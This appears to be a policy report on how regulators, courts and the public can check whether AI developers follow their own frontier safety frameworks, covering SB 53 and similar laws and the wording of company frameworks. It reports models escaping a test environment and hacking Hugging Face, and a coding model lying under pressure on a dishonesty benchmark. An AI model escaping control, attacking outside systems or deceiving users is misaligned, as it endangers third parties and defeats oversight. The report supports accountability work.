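# How outsiders can judge whether an AI developer followed its own safety framework

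## Safety frameworks and what it means to review one afterwards

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and respond to catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks, or escaping its developer's control. By December 2025, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had each published their own framework. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has required the largest developers to follow their frameworks.

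Somebody therefore has to be able to tell, after a model is released, whether the developer followed its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the staff who carry out a framework know what happened and nearly everyone else does not. The people who don't know include customers, governments, rival developers and often the company's own board.

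### What a framework contains

METR, a research organisation that proposed such policies in 2023, compared the twelve documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve include some deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a procedure for revising the policy.

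Most safety frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. The developer picks risk categories, typically biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each category, it works out how a model could contribute to a disaster and uses that to set a trigger, which is the condition, usually a level of capability, that makes a commitment apply. Staff or contractors then run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, to see whether it has reached the trigger. If it has, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further, such as protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or measures that stop users from misusing it. A person or committee has to decide that the safeguards are good enough.

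OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version current in December 2025, is a fair example. A model meets its "High" trigger for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice, someone with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the account of how the harm could come about. A reviewer will have difficulty judging how much help is meaningful and how much risk may remain once OpenAI has sufficiently minimized it.

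The first safety framework appeared in September 2023 as a voluntary policy, and the early frameworks were not written with outside review in mind. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. The move towards law began in June 2025, when an expert group convened by California's governor published its recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would draw on the industry's expertise but build robust ways to check safety claims independently. SB 53 followed within months and requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subjects, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating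 the Frontier* (2026) covers all three. In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which also deals with safety frameworks, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Mirroring industry practice made the laws easier to pass, but it also means that courts and regulators now have to apply documents that companies first wrote as statements of intent, or later versions of them.

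### Compliance, adequacy and truthfulness

Three questions about a framework are easily confused. Compliance is whether the developer did what its framework commits it to do. Adequacy is whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if the developer followed it. Truthfulness is whether the developer's public statements about either were correct. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, and their own proposal covers only compliance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to treat verifying a company's claims as a separate task from assessing its practice against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

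The answers can differ, as an invented case shows. Suppose a developer called Larch has a framework with a single commitment. Before Larch releases any model that scores above 60 per cent on a set of virology questions, its staff will spend ten working days trying to break the model's safeguards, and its safety director will sign off on the result. A new model scores 71 per cent. Staff spend the ten days, the director signs off, and Larch releases the model, so it has complied with its framework.

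Suppose biologists find that models scoring 45 per cent already give novices dangerous help. Larch has still complied, but its framework was inadequate because the threshold was too high. Or suppose the threshold was sound and the testing thorough, but the release announcement credited the testing to outside experts when only employees took part. Larch then passes on compliance and adequacy but fails on truthfulness. Finally, suppose the staff stopped after six days because they had found nothing new since the third day, and Larch openly reported that testing lasted six days. Larch was truthful and the public may have been no less safe, but it still broke its commitment.

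The three questions also call for different evidence. To judge adequacy, a reviewer has to assess how dangerous the model was and how well the safeguards would hold, and experts disagree about both. To judge compliance, a reviewer compares what the developer did with what the framework says. A judge who knows no virology can establish that six days falls short of a required ten. This is much of why compliance is attractive as a legal test, and it is also why a finding of compliance is weak evidence of safety. Truthfulness overlaps with the other two questions. For example, a developer that breaks its framework and then announces that it followed it has failed on both compliance and truthfulness.

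### Regulation through a firm's own plan

Laws that make firms write their own rules are older than AI. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. Some rules apply to the firm's actions and prescribe measures, such as a particular type of valve. Others apply to its output and prescribe results, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions, but leave the method open. (Both examples come from the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018).) Management-based regulation applies to planning and requires the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. Some laws also require the firm to carry out the plan.

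American meat and poultry plants have worked under a rule of this kind since the Department of Agriculture issued it in 1996. Each plant must review its whole production process, find the points where it can control contamination, and set a limit for each one. It then monitors those points, corrects any breach and keeps records. Government guides offer examples, but the plant chooses the limits. Capability thresholds in a safety framework serve much the same purpose as these limits, and the developer chooses them too.

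Coglianese and Lazer think the case for this approach is strongest when firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single set of measures suits them, and results are also too costly for the government to measure. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI meets both conditions. AI tools vary in purpose, design and training data, and they keep changing, so a regulator cannot know in advance which technical rules will work. They give the example of a ban on racial variables, which will not end discrimination if a model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. Harmful outputs are also often too numerous or too hard to define for an outsider to monitor. Coglianese and Crum conclude that the law should make firms look for the risks themselves and keep control of them, like a walker holding a dog's leash. They still allow for specific rules where good practice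 is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis line number to someone who asks about self-harm.

They are writing about all of AI, from cancer screening to film recommendations, and their argument applies less well to frontier developers. These few companies worry about similar catastrophes and build broadly similar systems, so the differences among them are a poor reason to let each write its own rules. Better reasons are the speed of change and the difficulty of measuring results, since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to learn whether a safeguard worked.

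The known weakness of the approach is that a firm can produce the paperwork without managing the risk. Coglianese and Crum concede that firms may "go through the motions" without continuing oversight, and that some form of auditing is necessary. The National Academies add that an agency may lack the expertise to review each firm's plan and how the firm carries it out. The record in other industries is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite research linking planning laws to lower toxic air pollution in the states that adopted them, and food-safety planning rules to fewer foodborne illnesses. But Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged the gains unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. Food safety is also easier to check than AI safety, because an inspector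 who distrusts a meat plant's paperwork can sample the meat. A reviewer can test an AI model too, but no test directly measures how likely a catastrophe was, so the reviewer must rely more on the records.

Much depends on whether the law requires a firm to follow its plan or only to write one. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they would use less, but it did not require them to comply with their plans, and it treated the plans as confidential. SB 53 requires AI developers to comply with their frameworks and make them public. However, a California Assembly committee's analysis of a 2025 draft noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the frameworks. Because developers write the frameworks they must follow, one with a modest or vague framework has fewer commitments to break. The state may change its approach. In *Governor Newsom’s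 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, the Governor put forward recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, with mandatory independent oversight. These are still proposals, so for now a review measures a developer against its own framework.

### What a reviewer needs

To decide whether a developer complied, a reviewer needs a commitment precise enough to test, the version of the framework in force at the time, a record of the decision, access to that record, and a standard for judging compliance. If any of these is missing or incomplete, the reviewer may be unable to reach a conclusion.

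A commitment must first be precise, because no evidence can show a breach of a promise that rules nothing out. Homewood and colleagues cite a line in Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so it would comply whether or not it consulted anyone. They would replace such clauses with stated conditions under which consultation is required. If a commitment is testable in principle but broad, they suggest that the company break it down into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. For example, the controls for a promise to keep a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release might include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release.

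A reviewer also needs to know which version of the framework applied at the time of a decision. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for revision, and OpenAI's original 2023 framework described its risk thresholds as speculative and open to refinement. A reviewer who judges a March decision by a version adopted in August may find a breach that never happened or miss a real one.

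The decision record is what people wrote down at the time about the evidence they had, their reasoning, and who decided and when. It can include board minutes, approval emails, evaluation results and system logs. Interviews help fill the gaps, though Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, feel loyal to colleagues or worry about confidentiality agreements.

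Such records mostly stay inside the company. Homewood and colleagues list about two dozen sources a reviewer could use and class only two as public: the company's own publications and access to the model through its ordinary programming interface. The publications include system cards, in which developers report a model's testing and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors read governance records and interview staff under secure conditions, then publish conclusions others can rely on. They do not think more publication by companies would be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

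Even when a reviewer has every document, someone has to decide what counts as a breach. Larch tested for six days instead of ten, which a reviewer could call noncompliance, partial compliance or a trivial departure, depending on the standard. Homewood and colleagues describe pass-or-fail grades, degrees of compliance, and grades that express how confident the reviewer is. They also expect that a reviewer will sometimes have to report that the information is inconclusive.

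Courts, regulators and the public have very different powers to review whether a developer followed its framework. In American litigation, a party can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and the court's judgment binds the parties. But a court has to wait for someone to bring a case, and it decides only the claims in front of it, often years after the event. A regulator can start a review without a lawsuit, within the limits set by its statute. Food inspectors are allowed to see a meat plant's plan and all related records, and Coglianese and Lazer describe environmental agencies that can arrive unannounced at a chemical facility to check whether the operator followed its own plan. An agency that oversees AI developers has such powers only if a legislature grants them.

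Journalists, researchers and customers have almost no power to compel a developer to do anything, and can penalize it only through publicity or by taking their business elsewhere. They can compare its published framework with a published system card and with whatever employees choose to disclose. This may reveal a missing report or a contradiction between two documents, but it can seldom establish that the developer carried out the internal steps it promised.

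## The laws that oblige developers to follow their own frameworks

SB 53 lets one outsider, California's attorney general, sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework. The attorney general has to show that the law covers the company and that the company did not follow its framework.

### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only "large frontier developers" to write and follow a framework. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's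 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill, lists the increase among the changes lawmakers made to answer opponents.

Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that makes such statements breaks the law without facing a fine under it.

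The law is also limited to catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The attorney general probably could not use SB 53 to enforce a promise in a developer's framework about, say, teenagers and chatbots.

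### The duty to comply

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developers it covers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law does not define these verbs, but their ordinary meanings differ. Implementing a framework means setting up the staff, tests and committees it describes, while complying with it means doing what it promises in each case. Larch, the invented developer that promised ten days of testing, had implemented its framework, since it had testers and a safety director with the power to sign off. It failed to comply when the testers stopped on the sixth day.

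The bill's operative text includes the words "comply with", but the official summary at its head omits them, which could mislead someone who reads only the summary. The penalty clause lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation. It doesn't mention intent or carelessness, so on its face, a company that misreads its own framework in good faith has still failed to comply. The severity of the lapse affects only the size of the penalty.

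The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model reaches them
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
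5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering or theft
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company internally so that it carries out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

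A developer must address every item, but the law sets no capability threshold, minimum amount of testing or required safeguard. The word "approaches" is undemanding, and the Assembly committee described the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. If that reading is right, a company could satisfy the fifth item by writing that it does not use third parties.

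The attorney general can therefore bring two kinds of claim about a framework. If it omits one of the ten matters, the developer has failed to publish a compliant document. If it covers all ten and the developer then acts differently, the developer has failed to comply with it. The law does not allow a claim that a framework was too weak if it was complete and the developer followed it.

### False and misleading statements

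The same section also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. It is not limited to official documents, so a statement in a blog post or an executive's interview could violate it.

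A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, so it cannot avoid legal trouble by saying nothing about compliance. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken to fulfil the framework. A summary that listed every step Larch took but omitted the four missing days could mislead readers even though each sentence was true.

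The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose Larch's press officer credited the testing to outside experts because she assumed the company always hired some. She was honest, but the statement was hardly reasonable if one message to the testing team would have corrected it. The case is harder if she asked and a manager gave her a wrong answer, because the act does not specify whose good faith counts when one employee speaks for a company and another knows the truth.

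Lawmakers added this exception late in the bill's passage, again in response to opponents. It can excuse an honest and reasonable mistake in what a developer said about following its framework, but the text has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

### Penalties and the attorney general

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer, depending on the violation's severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For the smallest companies that the framework duty covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the market leaders.

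The total depends on how a court counts violations, which the act does not specify. Four missing days of testing before one release might be one violation or four. If Larch used the same shortened schedule for three models, the attorney general would have a good argument for at least three.

The section provides only for monetary penalties. It does not let the attorney general hold back a model during a dispute, although the act preserves remedies under other laws. It also does not create an inspection body. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed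 that requirement.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives more weight to what remains, which it describes as a new system of reporting and oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees who work on these risks are legally protected from retaliation if they take concerns to the attorney general. These channels make the state more likely to hear about a disaster or a scandal. They are less suited to catching a lapse like Larch's, where nobody was harmed and the only people who knew about the missing days may have thought them unimportant.

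### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, including the two thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten matters a framework must address, the ban on false statements and the exception to that ban. The European Union's AI Act works differently.

| Law | What the developer must do | Date | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
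| California, SB 53 | Follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Follow a framework that describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" the same ten | 1 January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
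| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; a framework under the Code of Practice is one way to show this | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from California's in a few words that may be important. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter. A company arguably has to set out what it actually does about third-party assessment, for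 example, and would find it hard to defend a single general sentence as detail. No court has yet decided whether the wording makes a difference, since the act is not in force until January.

A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services may make rules to implement the state's act and may consider further reporting requirements. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over frameworks, though it can make rules that let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal scheme.

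Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but the framework duty begins a year later. So does a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section that contains the framework duty, and must describe any material deviations. The penalty clause omits "substantially" and applies to a developer that "fails to comply" with its framework. If a developer ran only six of the ten days of testing its framework promised, an auditor might find substantial compliance, but the attorney general could still sue over the missing four.

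The New York and Illinois acts expressly deny private citizens the right to sue under their framework provisions. California's act has no such clause, but it lets only the attorney general seek the penalty. In each of the three states, then, one elected official decides whether to seek these penalties, and that official may have other priorities.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not itself require a developer to write a safety framework. It presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has no revenue test.

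These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not use most of its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, supplies misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Providers whose models were already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

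A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice promises to write a state-of-the-art safety framework, implement it, update it and give the European Commission's AI Office access to it. The chapter prescribes more than the American laws do. Signatories must address four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable before they proceed.

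Article 55 allows developers to rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but the Code's opening pages state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised European standard, a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance. A developer that declines to sign the Code has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

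American attorneys general can enforce only compliance with the framework, while the Commission can also examine whether the developer's measures were adequate. If a signatory breaks its framework, the breach is evidence that it failed to assess or mitigate a risk as Article 55 requires, and the Commission may take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission can also act against a developer that fully followed its framework, if the framework left a systemic risk unmitigated.

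### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A second invented developer, Sorrel, promises in its framework only that staff will test a model's safeguards "as appropriate" before release. Sorrel tests for one day, while Larch, which promised ten days, tests for six. Larch has broken California law and Sorrel probably has not, even though Larch tested for longer. The law therefore gives both companies a reason to promise less in future.

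The most serious objection to a law that enforces whatever a company chooses to write is that it discourages specific commitments, even from companies acting in good faith. A developer may intend to test for ten days but prefer not to say so, because an unexpected delay or a change in method would then put it in breach. The good-faith exception does not help, since it applies only to statements and not to failures to follow the framework.

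Defenders of the approach can point first to SB 53's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". This definition gives the attorney general an argument against a document that lists aspirations but contains no procedures. The argument would not work against Sorrel, which could surround one elastic clause with pages of genuine procedures.

Another defence is that disclosure works because readers act on it. The law firm Akerman likens Illinois's act to federal securities law, in that the state requires disclosure and leaves the public and others to judge which models are good or bad. On this view, Sorrel suffers for its vagueness when customers, insurers and journalists notice that Larch promised more. The comparison is helpful only up to a point. Investors read a company's disclosures because their own money is at risk, but most of the people a catastrophe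 would hurt are not the developer's customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. The analogy also leaves out the duty to comply. A company that only has to disclose its practices loses little by being specific, provided it is accurate, but it has more reason to be vague if the law also punishes departures from its plan.

The size of the penalty weakens the objection somewhat. If $1 million is too little to make a rich company follow its framework, it is also too little to make the company rewrite the framework with less precise promises. But a finding that a developer broke the law has consequences beyond the fine, and a company's lawyers may want to avoid one however small the fine is. Raising the penalty, as New York and Illinois did for repeat violations, gives developers more reason to avoid precise promises.

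Audits don't remove the incentive either. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) welcomes the Illinois law for requiring outside checks of companies' safety commitments, and reports that New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. But the Illinois auditor checks a developer against the developer's own standards. Sorrel's auditor would have to judge whether one day was appropriate using only Sorrel's own views of what is appropriate.

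The better ways to discourage vague frameworks change what the developer has to write. New York takes a modest step in that direction by requiring detail, and its new office could go further by issuing rules that specify what an adequate description contains. The European approach removes more of the incentive to be vague, because a vague framework does not reduce the provider's duty under Article 55 and may make it harder for the provider to prove it met that duty. The drawback is that the Commission must then judge the risk itself.

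California's act does not make due care a legal duty for frontier developers, and the legislature seems to have known that this left a gap. Its findings state that the act is meant to create more transparency, and that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". In November 2026 the Governor proposed that the state set baseline standards, which would fill part of the gap, presumably because he thinks a duty to follow self-written rules is not enough.

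### Proposed amendments and federal preemption

OpenAI, which did not support SB 53 until after the Governor had signed it, has also pressed for the law to be amended. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is largely because loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury.

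In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for attempts to get past a third party's security. Only days remained in the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. In November baseline standards were still only a recommendation from the Governor, so developers' duty to follow their own frameworks appears to stand as enacted in 2025. The law may still change, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

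Congress could displace much of this. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also impose its own framework requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that its provisions on reviewing frameworks and publishing changes closely resemble those in the state laws. The draft would therefore change who enforces the rules more than what a framework looks like.

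Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal scheme for frontier safety yet proposed but still judges it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state AI laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would offer more in return for overriding state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care would directly address the complaint about vague promises, because a developer could breach it while keeping every promise in its framework.

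Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though the new Congress might produce a federal standard. No court is known to have struck down or suspended any of the three state laws. This kind of law is also spreading, and CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those that would require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

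## Wording that makes a commitment testable

Under the three state laws, an attorney general can hold a developer only to what it wrote in its framework, so a compliance review has to start with the wording. A commitment is testable if two competent reviewers with the same facts would agree on whether the developer kept it, even if they disagreed about whether the commitment was sensible.

### The parts of a commitment

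A fully specified commitment has seven parts: an actor, a trigger, an action, a standard the action must meet, a deadline, the evidence the developer must keep, and any exceptions. The fictional developer Larch's commitment on safeguard testing lacks several of these parts, although it sounds precise.

| Part | In Larch's commitment | What a reviewer cannot decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Staff test, the safety director signs off | Whether the right person made the decision |
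| Trigger | A score above 60 per cent | Whether the commitment applied to this model |
| Action | Trying to break the safeguards | Whether what the company did counts |
| Standard | Ten working days, but no required result | Whether the company did enough |
| Deadline | Before release | Whether late action is a breach |
| Evidence | None | Whether the action happened, if memories differ |
| Exceptions | None | Whether an emergency excuses a departure |

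Larch was easy to fault for stopping after six days because it had committed to a specific number of days. But it never wrote down what the director had to find before signing, so it would have complied even if the testers had broken the safeguards on all ten days and the director had signed anyway. Larch also did not specify how many attempts the model gets at each question in the trigger test, so staff could run the test twice, get scores of 58 and then 63, and rely on the 58.

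A commitment with no exceptions is usually easier to review, because the developer has to keep it every time. A missing trigger or standard makes review harder, because the developer will supply its own, probably after it knows the test results and has a launch date. Even a written trigger can be disputed, as happened in 2026 over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Clauses from four current frameworks

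OpenAI still has its Preparedness Framework, but it designates a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. California can therefore enforce the wording of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model reaches the middle cyber tier, for instance, if it substantially helps small organisations by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI calls harmful manipulation exploratory and has no settled tiers for it.

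OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with these tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so the qualification covers whether it makes an estimate at all. Suppose OpenAI released a model without estimating its tier for loss of control. A reviewer would have to decide whether an estimate was both appropriate and practicable, and OpenAI could defend itself by showing that either condition wasn't met. The clause includes no test for either condition, and it doesn't specify who decides or require that person to write down a reason.

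A second clause gives OpenAI discretion over whether to find that a model has crossed a threshold. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and compares the scores with levels it has "pre-determined" as signs that a model may have crossed one. A reviewer could check whether OpenAI fixed those levels before it ran the tests. But the finding also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so OpenAI could still find that a model had not crossed the threshold even if its scores exceeded every level. OpenAI reports that it has used this discretion cautiously, treating some models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, but it does not commit to doing so again.

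The deployment rule keeps the Preparedness Framework's soft standard, under which safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable. The next commitment is easier to check because it requires OpenAI to document why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. If no such document exists, OpenAI has broken its framework. If the document is dated a month after release, a reviewer again cannot tell whether OpenAI complied, because the clause has no deadline.

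Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains some of the most precise clauses in any current framework. It commits Anthropic to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Each report must cover the models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication, and Anthropic must share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. A reviewer can check these commitments with just a calendar and an access log. However, they are probably not enforceable under SB 53, because Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

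Anthropic has had more difficulty with its triggers. One threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which version 3.0 described as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers could be twice as productive without capabilities advancing twice as fast, so a model might cross the threshold on one reading and stay well below it on the other. In April, Anthropic chose the reading about capabilities. In July, it revised the threshold again and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

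Under the current text, a model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is met if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the work, and finds it plausible that automation is substantially responsible. A reviewer can check the arithmetic, but judging whether automation was responsible requires knowing how fast progress would have been without it, which nobody can observe. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so a reviewer should ask for a record of those calls.

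Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not make clear who must approve a model for external deployment. The company will deploy a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The governance section states that responsibilities are clearly defined and allocated, but does not say who holds them. A reviewer who found an approval signed by a product executive could not tell from the published text whether that executive had the authority to give it. Anthropic, by contrast, assigns final approval of its risk reports to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

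Google DeepMind's framework also has an exception about as wide as the rule. When a model reaches one of the critical capability levels, the company's triggers for severe risk, the model's security must meet a recommended level, or the company must "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The company gives examples of when security might be adequate, such as when it matches what others apply to similar models, but the list is not exhaustive. The company could breach this clause by making no assessment, but it is hard to see how else it could. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the Frontier Risk newsletter, judged the new version an improvement but found that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

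In its framework of 30 June, xAI (2026) commits to proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who determines this. The framework also has a sentence about reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" that appears word for word in OpenAI's document. OpenAI lists its tiers but xAI does not, so a reviewer has nothing to compare xAI's model with.

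### A number can be precise and still inadequate

xAI's earlier frameworks had numbers. In the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set two criteria for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. The MASK criterion was already in the version from August 2025.

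The MASK test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post from the AI Lab Watch blog, gives an example in which the model first says whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. It then plays a marketing assistant at the zoo, with instructions to persuade tourists to visit, and a tourist asks the same question. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, that counts as a lie.

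This threshold worked rather well for checking compliance, because anyone could compare it with the results xAI published. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), released six days after the August framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model. xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but the criterion had no exception for coding models.

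xAI did have one possible defence. xAI (2025) opened the August framework by describing thresholds that it "may utilize", which could make all of them optional. The AI Lab Watch post treats the criterion as unconditional, and that seems the better reading, since a specific statement about what xAI requires for deployment should outweigh a loose phrase in the introduction. Still, a single "may" on the first page gave the company something to argue with. SB 53 was not yet in force. But the December version repeated both the threshold and the "may", and xAI presented that version as complying with SB 53. A similar result in the first half of 2026 could therefore have been a matter for the attorney general.

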